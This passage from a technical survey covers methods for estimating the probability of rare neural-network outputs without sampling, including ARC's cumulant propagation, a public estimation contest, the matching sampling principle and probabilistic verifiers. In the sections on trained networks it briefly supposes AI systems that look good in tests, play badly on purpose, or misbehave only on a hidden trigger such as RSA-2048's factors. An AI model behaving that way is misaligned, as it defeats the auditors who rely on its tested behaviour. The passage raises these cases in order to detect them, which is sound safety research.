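Setting unknown cumulants to zero is an example of a more general rule, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make precise in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. When two events have no known connection, the rule is to estimate the probability that both happen by multiplying their probabilities, and to revise the estimate if someone finds a connection. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for a chosen output of SHA-256 relies on this rule.

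Mathematicians use the same reasoning about prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody has proved how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but presuming that the two events are independent gives a probability of (1/ln N)². If x is an odd prime, however, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and other corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent, and the result seems to agree with actual counts. For x and x + 1, the same presumption implies with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs are both prime, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of the two numbers is always even.

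An estimate of this kind can therefore be completely wrong, and the probability it gives does not account for connections nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues accept this because a best guess is usually much easier to find than a proof.

Christiano and colleagues are more troubled by guesses that contradict one another. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and Y has a covariance of 0.9 with both X and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, cumulant propagation assumes it is zero. This gives (X − 2Y + Z)² a mean of −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. A better default in this case is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a mean of 0.42. For higher cumulants, they know of no fix that avoids an exponential increase in running time. For logic circuits, the method can even give probabilities below zero or above one.

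People can also manipulate the estimates by choosing which facts to report. Suppose the unknown quantity is the sum of a thousand terms, each +1 or −1, and the default guess is zero. Someone who reports only the terms equal to +1 can push the estimate up to about 500, although every report is true. A developer who wanted a low estimate of the failure probability might similarly point out only the correlations that reduce it. Christiano and colleagues show that letting two opponents take turns presenting arguments doesn't always solve the problem, though they suspect that it arises only for badly behaved quantities.

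### An example by hand

Suppose the input is a single number x from the standard normal distribution. One unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the network's output is their sum. By the formula above, each unit has a mean of 0.399, and a similar calculation gives a variance of 0.341. The output's mean is exactly 0.798.

If the analyst assumes the two units are independent, the calculated variance of the output is 0.682. But the units are never positive at the same time, so their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Including this covariance gives the true variance, 0.363.

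Suppose the target behaviour is an output above 3. The output is the absolute value of x, so the true probability is 0.0027. The table shows the probability an analyst would calculate from different summaries, starting with a normal distribution and then adding the simplest correction for each higher cumulant.

| Summary of the output | Variance | Estimated probability of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|---|
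| Mean and variance, assuming independence | 0.682 | 0.0038 |
| Mean and variance, including the covariance | 0.363 | 0.00013 |
| The same, with the third cumulant | 0.363 | 0.0012 |
| The same, with the fourth cumulant | 0.363 | 0.0019 |
| True distribution | 0.363 | 0.0027 |

A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives an estimated probability that is too low by a factor of about 20. The real distribution has a longer upper tail, which the mean and variance don't show. An analyst who checked only the average output would find a perfect match and miss the error.

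The first estimate happens to be closer to the truth only because its two errors partly cancel. It uses too large a variance and too thin a tail, so correcting the variance alone makes the estimate worse.

### Wide networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center tested cumulant propagation on untrained multilayer perceptrons in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who studied rare tokens with Hilton.) They drew the weights at random, as developers do at the start of training, and used independent standard normal numbers as inputs. Their algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its mean output over all inputs. They average over networks only afterwards, to measure how accurate the algorithm usually is.

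Random weights make the problem easier. Each sum in a wide layer combines many unrelated contributions, so it is close to normal and its higher cumulants are small. The approximation in step 3 also improves with width, because it keeps only the first term of a series and omits the terms with the square and higher powers of the covariance. In a random layer of n units, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, or about 0.06 when n is 256, and its square is about 0.004. The omitted terms are much larger in the example by hand, where x and −x have a covariance of −1. There, step 3 gives −0.25 for the covariance after ReLU, but the true value is −0.159.

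A unit's variance, or covariance with itself, doesn't shrink like this. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances and the corresponding higher-order terms separately and more exactly. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises part of the next order. Without these two changes, widening the network no longer reduced the error. With them, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so if the method tracks third-order cumulants, doubling the width divides the error by eight.

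A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so one run of the network takes about n² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reduce the typical error to ε, for a total of about n²/ε² operations. The best version of cumulant propagation needs at most a constant times n/ε² operations, which is smaller by a factor of n, because it stores the third- and higher-order cumulants compactly. The simplest version only matches the running time of sampling.

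The proof applies to networks of fixed depth, to an average over random weights, and to error targets at least as strict as ε² of order 1/n². It also requires a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU. Because the constants could be large, the formula doesn't show how wide a network has to be before the method has an advantage.

Wu and colleagues therefore tested it on ReLU networks of up to 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion sampled runs per network to establish the true means. With 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases it reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the operations. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold.

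### Estimating a rare output

To turn the mean into a probability, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if a unit's sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The mean of this function is the probability that the sum exceeds 3, as in the example worked by hand. The network again had 4 hidden layers and a width of 256. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as many operations as running the network 5,695 times.

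For that number of runs, 1/N is about 1.8 in 10,000. At probabilities below this, plain counting does worse than always answering zero. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 per cent at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 in a million. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to be that accurate. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all the other methods down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, or about 2 in 100 million. For still rarer outputs, no method did much better than answering zero.

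One competing method fitted a normal distribution to the last sum in ordinary runs, much like the Gaussian Logit Difference method. Its estimates were worse, mostly because it ignored the third and higher cumulants, as in the second row of the table. Another method also measured the third cumulant from samples. It ranked second, behind the calculation from the weights, so both that calculation and the extra cumulant helped.

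This seems to be the strongest evidence so far that calculating without running the network can give a useful probability for an event that ordinary testing would miss. But the event is very convenient for calculation, because it is a single threshold on a nearly normal sum, in a network with random weights and inputs that follow a known formula. A harmful answer from a chatbot has none of these properties, and adapting the method to trained networks is a separate problem.

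A developer could also use such estimates in training, as the earlier work on rare tokens proposed. Wu and colleagues trained a network with 8 units per hidden layer to imitate a random network with 16, using calculated errors instead of sampled ones. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### Depth and running time

Errors in the summary pass from layer to layer, so depth is a serious problem for the method, whereas the error of plain sampling doesn't grow with depth. With 8 hidden layers and a width of 256, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, a network twice as deep has to be twice as wide to keep the same limit on the error.

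The algorithms also don't yet save time, even though they use fewer operations than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often take longer to reach the same accuracy. The code spends much of its time on a small share of the operations, which it performs inefficiently. The published operation counts also leave out redundant arithmetic that the existing program performs but a better one would avoid. The researchers expect that more programming work would close most of the gap.

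### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, invited the public to find better algorithms. A contestant's program receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the mean of every unit in the last layer within a fixed budget of operations. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, although it admitted that its own methods broke down as networks got deeper.

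| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 34 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prize money | — | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The budget is enough for about 32,000 ordinary runs of the network in the warm-up and about 65,000 in each of the two later phases.

Sampling did better than the organisers had expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, though they still expected depth to be a challenge.

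*Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote with one contestant, suggests why sampling was hard to beat. Covariance propagation scored 4.4 times worse than 5,000 ordinary runs. The contestant tried three formulas for the covariances that were more accurate, but none helped. The exact formula was the worst of the three because the error it removed had been cancelling part of another error. The same thing happens in the example worked by hand, where correcting only the variance makes the estimate of the tail worse.

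The contestant then switched to sampling and made it more efficient. They paired every input with its negative. The average of ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) is half the absolute value of z, which has a variance of 0.091, whereas the average of two unrelated draws has a variance of 0.170. The covariance that an analyst has to remember in the example worked by hand is what nearly halves the sampling variance in the first layer, though the benefit shrinks in later layers. The contestant also adjusted each batch of inputs to make its covariances exactly right. The final entry scored 23 times better than the one based on covariance propagation.

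*A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports one team's results for networks 256 units wide. The organisers' third-order method beat sampling by a factor of 46 at 4 layers but only 1.3 at 32 layers, where it was also unstable. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. The same team calculated that errors in a layer's mean values neither grow nor fade as they pass through later layers, so the errors from every layer accumulate.

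Another team found that multiplying the results of covariance propagation by 0.992 cut the mean squared error to about a third. This correction made covariance propagation as accurate as the third-order method, with a 500th of the computation. Nobody has derived the number from theory, so an analyst who uses it is relying partly on past comparisons with sampled runs. There is no reason to expect the same correction to work for a different kind of network.

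Some of the strongest published entries are hard to classify as either sampling or deduction. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of directions, spaced to give exact averages for all polynomials up to the fifth degree. It scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling benchmark. The method uses no random numbers, but it still runs the network on inputs and averages the outputs. Christiano and colleagues had already noted that removing the randomness doesn't turn sampling into deduction, because the analyst still learns nothing about why the network behaves as it does.

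Other teams combined the two approaches. One team used a quick calculation from the weights to sort units into almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain, then used its samples on the uncertain ones. Its entry had the lowest error of those published, before adjusting for the amount of computation used. The team also found that units near the threshold tend to switch on together, which a method that treats units as independent can't represent.

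The team that tested the third-order method at different depths used calculated means to correct sampled ones. Suppose a unit in the middle of the network has a calculated mean of 0.50, but its average over the sampled inputs is 0.52. The sample is slightly unrepresentative, and the analyst can adjust the estimated output to compensate. This correction reduced the sampling error by a factor of about 2.4 on networks the team hadn't used for tuning. The gain depends on how accurate the calculated mean is, since an error in it passes into the final estimate.

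The best methods may be unpublished. According to the census, the top entries on the public leaderboard had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the published methods, and their authors had released nothing. The reference answers came from about a billion runs per network, so they contain some sampling error. The top entries' errors were not much larger than this sampling error, so they might partly reflect a good fit to the particular reference sample. AIcrowd planned to base the final ranking on networks that contestants had never seen.

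The contest also tested estimates of averages, the task sampling is best suited to, and no round involved estimating the probability of a rare event. Sixty-five thousand runs measure a mean quite accurately but give almost no information about an event with a probability of one in 10 million. The success of sampling in Phase 1 therefore doesn't contradict the paper's results on rare outputs, although errors in the means and covariances would also make an estimate of the tail inaccurate.

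Phase 2 should be more favourable than Phase 1 to methods based on the weights. Its networks have 16 layers of 1,024 units, so the ratio of depth to width (L/n) is 1/64, down from 1/8 in Phase 1. The ratio was also 1/64 in the four-layer networks on which cumulant propagation beat sampling. But contestants couldn't submit the third-order version of the paper's algorithm unchanged, because by its published operation counts it would need about 9 trillion operations on a Phase 2 network, four times the budget. Covariance propagation would need only about 5 per cent of the budget, but it is less accurate.

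When Phase 2 opened, AIcrowd was still checking the Phase 1 entries on new networks. The deadline for Phase 2 submissions was 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd was due to announce the winners on 15 November, according to a contestant's post on its forum. AIcrowd does not appear to have published final results for either phase, so it is unclear whether any method that avoids sampling outperformed sampling on the wider networks.

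## Can the calculation from weights be extended to trained networks?

The networks in the contest had random weights, so they could do nothing useful or dangerous. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its results on such networks to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the inductive step, which would follow a network through training, to be much harder. ARC has a conjecture about what should be possible, a plan for trained networks, and partial results on one very simple kind. It can't yet carry out the plan on even the smallest trained networks it has studied.

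### What training changes

Cumulant propagation discards high-order cumulants, which causes little error in a wide layer with random weights. But training adjusts all the weights together and can create a strong relation among many activations that does not appear in any small group of them.

Suppose that ten activations are each +1 or −1 and that their product is always +1. Any nine of them can behave like independent fair coin tosses, so every cumulant up to the ninth order matches that of ten independent tosses. If a later part of the network produces the target behaviour only when the product is −1, the true probability is zero, but an analyst who tracks cumulants only up to the ninth order would calculate one half. Including the tenth-order cumulants would correct the error, but a layer of 256 units has about 10²⁴ of them, counting duplicates.

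Random weights would rarely produce such a relation, but training might, for example on data with check digits. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, gives essentially this reason for not expecting cumulant propagation to work on trained weights. After training, the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones, so an analyst who drops the high-order cumulants may drop the most important ones.

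### Three conditions, each one in a million

ARC wants to supply the missing information as a description of the network's structure. Its example is a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and an analyst who has studied the network, the detector and the inputs knows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

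Three million runs, a million for each condition, give only a rough answer. The analyst can expect to see each condition once on average, and has only about a 25 per cent chance of seeing all three at least once. With 100 million runs for each condition, the relative error is 10 per cent for each estimate and about 17 per cent for the product of the three. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs to be as accurate, which is about 100 billion times as many.

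The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose one input in 10 million has some feature that raises the probability of each condition to one in ten. The feature accounts for only 1 per cent of the cases of each condition, and the correlation between any two conditions is about 0.001. Yet the probability that all three hold is about 10⁻⁷ × 0.1³ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100 million times the analyst's estimate.

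| Relation between the conditions | Probability of all three |
|---|---|
| They never all occur together | 0 |
| Independent | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| A common cause behind 1% of the cases of each | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| They always occur together | 10⁻⁶ |

The analyst couldn't discover this from 3 million runs, because any given pair of conditions would occur together in only about one run in a billion. The analyst has to use the structure of the network, the detector and the inputs to establish that the conditions are independent. The accuracy of a method that multiplies small probabilities therefore depends on how well it accounts for any dependence between the conditions.

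### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture is that, for any kind of network, some algorithm can calculate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time, provided it has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. It uses the following symbols:

- M is the architecture and θ the weights. M_θ(c, x) is the output, with the detector included, so that its average can be the probability of a catastrophe.
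- x is a random input, and c is a second random input called the context.
- π is the explanation, which ARC also calls advice. Its length is at most a constant times the length of θ.
- ε is the tolerance, and G is the estimator.

The principle holds that for every M there is a G, and for every θ there is a π, such that for every ε above zero:

- G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
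- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))];
- G is mechanistic.

Here E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. If ε is 0.01, G is allowed to take about as long as 10,000 runs. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, must be at most 1/10,000 of the average variance, the same error that sampling would achieve with 10,000 runs.

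ARC includes the context c so that G can't satisfy the formula by copying a stored answer, which would explain nothing. The first version of the principle had no c, so π could simply contain the average output. Now π has to be fixed before c is drawn, and the correct answer depends on c. A 100-bit context has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many for π to contain an answer for each. For a chatbot, c might be the opening of a conversation and x the rest of it.

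The error limit applies to an average over contexts, so G could still be badly wrong in a rare context. ARC can't require accuracy in every context, because a context might encode an arbitrary program, and an explanation prepared beforehand would contain nothing about that program.

An estimator that only matched sampling would also be useless for rare behaviour. With a budget of 10,000 runs and a behaviour with a probability of one in a million, an algorithm that always returned zero would easily meet the error limit. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, including trained ones, as in the example of the three conditions. The principle doesn't imply this.

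ARC doesn't make a stronger conjecture because some facts about a network may have no explanation. Suppose a network takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1, but only the first ten bits affect the result. By chance, it returns 1 for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can then check all 1,024 cases. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49 per cent from 50. But if G can make only 512 checks, it has to treat the remaining cases as evenly split, and it will do only a little better than sampling.

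### What counts as mechanistic

Plain sampling meets the limits on time and error without any explanation, so the principle is interesting only because it requires G to be mechanistic. ARC uses the word informally, mainly to mean that G may not treat the cases it has checked as representative of the rest.

For example, suppose a simple calculation predicts that a network with 20-bit inputs has an average output of zero, but the network returns 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only the hundred cases it has checked, which gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but G may not output 1 without that explanation.

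An estimate of 0.0001 would be silly for most purposes, but the rule makes more sense for a network that may have learned to behave well in tests, because a hundred good answers are then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same rule to every part of a network and to anything an analyst derives from the network. If two units are correlated in 100 samples, the analyst cannot assume they are correlated in general. The analyst can still use randomness to decide which parts to examine closely. By this rule, the multiplier of 0.992 that helped one team in the contest would not be mechanistic.

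Winer also describes the idea more loosely: the analyst breaks a network into pieces that are each too simple to be dangerous, and independent enough that they aren't dangerous together either. Studying each unit separately isn't enough, because any dangerous behaviour would depend on how the units interact. Winer says that readers won't fully understand the concept from his account.

### Building the explanation during training

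Under the principle, an explanation exists, but a developer also needs a way to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights θ. An explaining algorithm E follows the same training run and produces an explanation π, taking at most a constant times as long as T. The error limit applies to an average over seeds as well as contexts. If E takes as long as T, training and explaining together cost the developer twice as much as training alone, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

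People wouldn't be able to read the explanation, which could be as large as the network. Only G would use it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano and his readers discuss the example of a chess program. The method would never produce a statement that the program wasn't trying to win. But if the program played badly on purpose in certain positions, its calculated chance of winning would be lower there, because the explanation has to include whatever causes the bad moves.

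ARC wants to watch the training because the finished weights might not be enough. Winer says most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the weights alone could succeed. There is no evidence that ordinary training does this, but ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case.

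This would limit who could use the method. An outside auditor who received only the final weights would have no training run to follow. Developers also build new products on networks they trained earlier, and Matolcsi thinks ARC might then have to ask for a new network trained from scratch.

G also cannot check that the explanation π is accurate. ARC argues that it doesn't need to, because the guarantee covers the average training run. ARC thinks an estimator that could verify its explanation might have to run longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, so a trillion times longer for a network with a trillion weights. An auditor who got both the weights and the explanation from a developer would therefore have to trust the program that wrote the explanation. Christiano and colleagues had already shown that someone can bias this sort of estimate by reporting only selected true facts.

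### Results on trained networks

The problems ARC has solved contain no learned numbers. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) describe methods for several of them in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* and note that these problems resemble networks with random weights, not trained ones. One is equivalent to finding the probability that every unit in a single layer of random ReLU units is off. If the units were independent, 20 of them would all be off about once in a million inputs (2⁻²⁰), but units with similar weights tend to switch off together. In 2025, ARC listed the same problem with learned weights as unsolved.

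ARC's first serious attempt to handle training covers networks with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and training by gradient descent sets only the weights out of it. ARC approximates the output, before a final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The polynomial's coefficients determine all the cumulants, including the high-order ones that cumulant propagation would drop.

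For example, with one input x from a standard normal distribution, the polynomial might be 2 + 3x + 0.5(x² − 1). Its mean is 2, its variance is 3² + 2 × 0.5² = 9.5, and its third cumulant is 6 × 3² × 0.5 + 8 × 0.5³ = 28. An analyst can calculate all three from the coefficients without running anything. With many inputs and high powers of each, every cumulant becomes an infinite sum of products of coefficients.

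ARC puts the coefficients in the explanation, which has enough room for them if the budget of 1/ε² runs is smaller than the number of hidden units. It believes a program could learn the coefficients while the network trains. Adding up the infinite sum is harder. Brute force is fast enough to approximate it when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but in late 2025 ARC was still looking for a fast enough method when the layer is merely large. ARC also thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. Even a full solution would cover only a narrow case, since most networks have many layers and training changes all of them.

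As of June 2026, Winer could not name a non-trivial problem in which ARC fully understood how to identify structure and use it in an estimate. He suspects that the best way to express structure is a form of compression. If a network's weights are unusual, there should be a shorter description of how to produce them, and the weights might look typical again relative to that description. Methods for random weights might then apply. He calls these ideas half-baked and thinks that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

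Those simple examples include ARC's AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One of them has only 432 weights. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. A commenter on his post claims to have explained them with a tool. It calculates the 432-weight network's accuracy as 95.3019 per cent, which matches the sampled figure to every digit given. The match is suspiciously close, because a fresh sample of a million runs would typically differ from the true accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points. The tool may have matched one particular sample, including its errors, instead of calculating the average over all inputs. The commenter has kept the code private.

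### Inputs from the real world

An analyst with a complete explanation of a network would still need a description of its inputs, and no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

His proposal is to learn the input distribution from examples and treat only the network mechanistically. There is no way to deduce how often people ask for help with homework, so someone has to count. He considers this safe because training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped ordinary data to deceive them. (He makes an exception for poisoned data.)

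With an assumed form for the input distribution, it can be possible to estimate the probability of a behaviour that never occurs in the sample, but the estimate depends on that assumption being right. Suppose the input is one number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the target behaviour occurs when the number is above 5. If the true mean is 0, the probability is about 2.9 in 10 million, and 10,000 examples will almost certainly include no number above 5. But the examples determine the mean to within about 0.01, which is enough to calculate the probability to within about 5 per cent.

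If one input in 10,000 instead comes from a distribution three times as wide, the probability is about 5 in a million, nearly 18 times as large. The 10,000 examples would contain only about one input from the wider distribution, and it probably wouldn't stand out. The calculation still gives an answer when the assumed shape is wrong, and we can't tell from the answer that it is wrong.

ARC also suggests attaching a generative model, a second network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. The combined system then has a precise input distribution. But the resulting probability applies to the inputs the generative model produces, which may differ from those of real users, and the analyst has to explain a second trained network.

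Matolcsi mainly worries that many of a network's behaviours have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data contains that sequence, and nobody expects an analysis of the weights to derive this from anything deeper. If an explanation may include such facts without further reasons, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to", which would defeat its purpose.

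ARC's current answer is to separate facts about the data, which an explanation may assume in as simple a form as possible, from facts about the computation, which it has to derive. If a model plans and remembers, its good behaviour should depend on its internal computation, and so shouldn't count as a simple fact about the data. The distinction seems reasonable, but ARC hasn't tested it, and Christiano lists making it work among the centre's most ambitious goals.

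Even a perfect estimate might not help prevent bad behaviour on some inputs. Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's, in which an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factorised. Any input distribution that people could construct today would give those factors an astronomically small probability. The estimate would be correct, but training the network to reduce it would hardly change what the AI does when it sees the factors. ARC accepts this and says its method must eventually handle distributions from which nobody can feasibly draw samples. Matolcsi knew of no proposal for handling them.

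### Do explanations exist, and can anyone find them?

*Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends Matolcsi's three posts to anyone who wants to understand the objections to ARC's work. Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan succeeds at about zero. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its own work obsolete. Both think the plan will probably fail, and they disagree more about whether the small chance of success is worth pursuing.

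The plan depends on the assumption that every surprising fact about a computation has a reasonably short explanation. Matolcsi doubts this even for mathematics. He cites the Hadamard conjecture, according to which certain square tables of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by four. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC looked for a simple reason for it to be true and found none. ARC therefore has to hold that either the conjecture is false or a simple reason exists but hasn't been found.

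Christiano replies that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained surprising results in essentially every case, and that trained networks differ from other computations only in being more complex. He thinks this is very likely true. But the historical record may be biased, because people tend to study phenomena they have some hope of understanding.

Both sides are much less certain that anyone can find the explanations. An earlier Alignment Research Center post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, called this step the natural candidate for the main technical risk and said there was no simple reason to expect it to be feasible. Matolcsi describes one way the search could fail. A network might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A program searching for better explanations could then use up its computing power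 rediscovering gravity before it reached anything related to deception.

ARC no longer plans to choose which facts to explain. It wants one explanation that covers all the structure a network has learned, which is a larger task. It leaves the unstructured details to the estimator, which can work through more of them when it has more time. Christiano bases his hope partly on the history of mathematics, in which people have both found and explained interesting phenomena by hand. He argues that if gradient descent can find complex behaviour, it may be able to find the explanations too. He still gives this less than even odds, and thinks there is a significant chance that, if the plan fails, ARC will know within six to twelve months.

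### The conjecture that failed

The lack of a definition of "mechanistic" is also a practical problem, because nobody can tell a computer to search for something undefined. For about six months in 2026, ARC worked on a conjecture that offered a possible substitute for a definition. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), a note published on 4 December, describes the conjecture and how it failed.

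ARC conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling with N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit. Under the conjecture, some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which requires its squared error to fall slightly faster than 1/N, by roughly a logarithmic factor. The improvement would be small, but having a finite sum is a precise mathematical property, and AI systems could search for estimators that have it.

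ARC found such estimators for several problems, including the proportion of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. When ARC was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. ARC confirmed the counterexample with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

Strictly, the counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture about random functions that measures the work of estimating by how many times the estimator looks up a value. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the main version, which concerns computing time, is very likely false too, although a proof may require an extra assumption about which problems are hard for computers. They are confident that the counterexample shows a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording.

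The result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling. It also doesn't rule out a large advantage on particular networks, such as one with a structure like the three independent conditions. A very small general advantage is also possible in theory. For instance, an error proportional to 1/(N ln ln N) eventually falls faster than sampling's, but its sum over all N is still infinite. Hilton and colleagues call the result a small negative update about the principle and the feasibility of ARC's plans.

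The substitute also had a weakness independent of the counterexample. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often outperform sampling in the way the conjecture required, but they aren't mechanistic. A computer search for estimators with a finite total could therefore have returned such methods.

The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now consider it a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since shifted towards conceptual questions that it can't yet state precisely enough to give to an AI system.

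## Can the probability be bounded by proof?

ARC's estimates come without guarantees. Other researchers write programs called verifiers, which prove statements about all the inputs in a region at once. Some verifiers can prove bounds on a probability, but so far these bounds are informative mainly for networks with a handful of inputs.

### Estimates, confidence limits and sound bounds

ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise crewless aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and six layers of 50 units. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025, first posted in May 2024) compares several ways of finding how often such a network breaks a safety rule when its inputs are uniformly random. Another team's program took nearly nine hours to compute the exact answer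 for one network, which is 1.43 per cent.

An estimate is a best guess at the probability. If 14 of 1,000 random runs break the rule, the estimate is 1.4 per cent. An upper confidence limit, like those for clean tests, can be too low by chance. One program gave an upper limit of 3.61 per cent after about a minute, at 99.9 per cent confidence. A sound upper bound is proved, so it can be too low only if an assumption of the proof is false. After ten seconds, Boetius and colleagues' own program had proved that the rate was between 0.17 and 2.92 per cent, and after an hour it had narrowed the range to between 1.12 and 1.75 per cent.

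For a failure this common, sampling takes much less computation than proof. The network has only about 13,000 weights, so an ordinary computer can run it a million times in seconds. Those runs would give a 99.9 per cent confidence interval of about 1.39 to 1.47 per cent, narrower than the range proved in an hour. Proof is more useful when failures are too rare for sampling, because a sound verifier never certifies a region as free of failures if it contains even one failing input.

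Some researchers use the word "sound" more loosely, for bounds that hold only with a stated confidence. The paper that applied Clopper–Pearson limits to harmful output uses it this way in its title. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to tighten a verifier's bounds, which then also hold only at a chosen confidence level. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound".

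### The range of outputs over a region

A verifier starts with a region of inputs, usually a box that gives each input a lowest and a highest value. The simplest way to bound the outputs is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and a highest value at each step through the network. A weighted sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their highest and those with negative weights are at their lowest. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so the verifier can apply it to just the two ends of the range.

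The resulting range always contains the true one but may be much wider. In the earlier network, one unit computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output adds them. If x is between −1 and 1, each unit is between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2. But the output is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never both positive.

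This kind of error grows quickly with depth. Suppose every unit takes a weighted sum of 50 inputs, half with a weight of 0.2 and half with −0.2, and then applies ReLU. Each layer makes the calculated ranges five times as wide, so after six layers they are more than 15,000 times as wide. If the units varied independently, the actual spread of their values would shrink slightly at each layer.

Linear bound propagation reduces the error by keeping each limit as a formula in the inputs instead of a fixed number. If a sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is never below zero and never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these formulas, x cancels and the upper limit is 1, which is the output's true maximum.

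The verifier needs no approximation for a unit whose sum cannot change sign within the region, because the unit is always on or always off there (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025, *BaB-prob*). Fewer units can switch in a smaller region, so the bounds are usually tighter. CROWN, a widely used program for computing linear bounds, can process many regions at once on a graphics processor.

### Adding up the regions

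Boetius and colleagues turn these ranges into limits on a probability by a method called branch and bound:

1. Compute a range for the output on each region.
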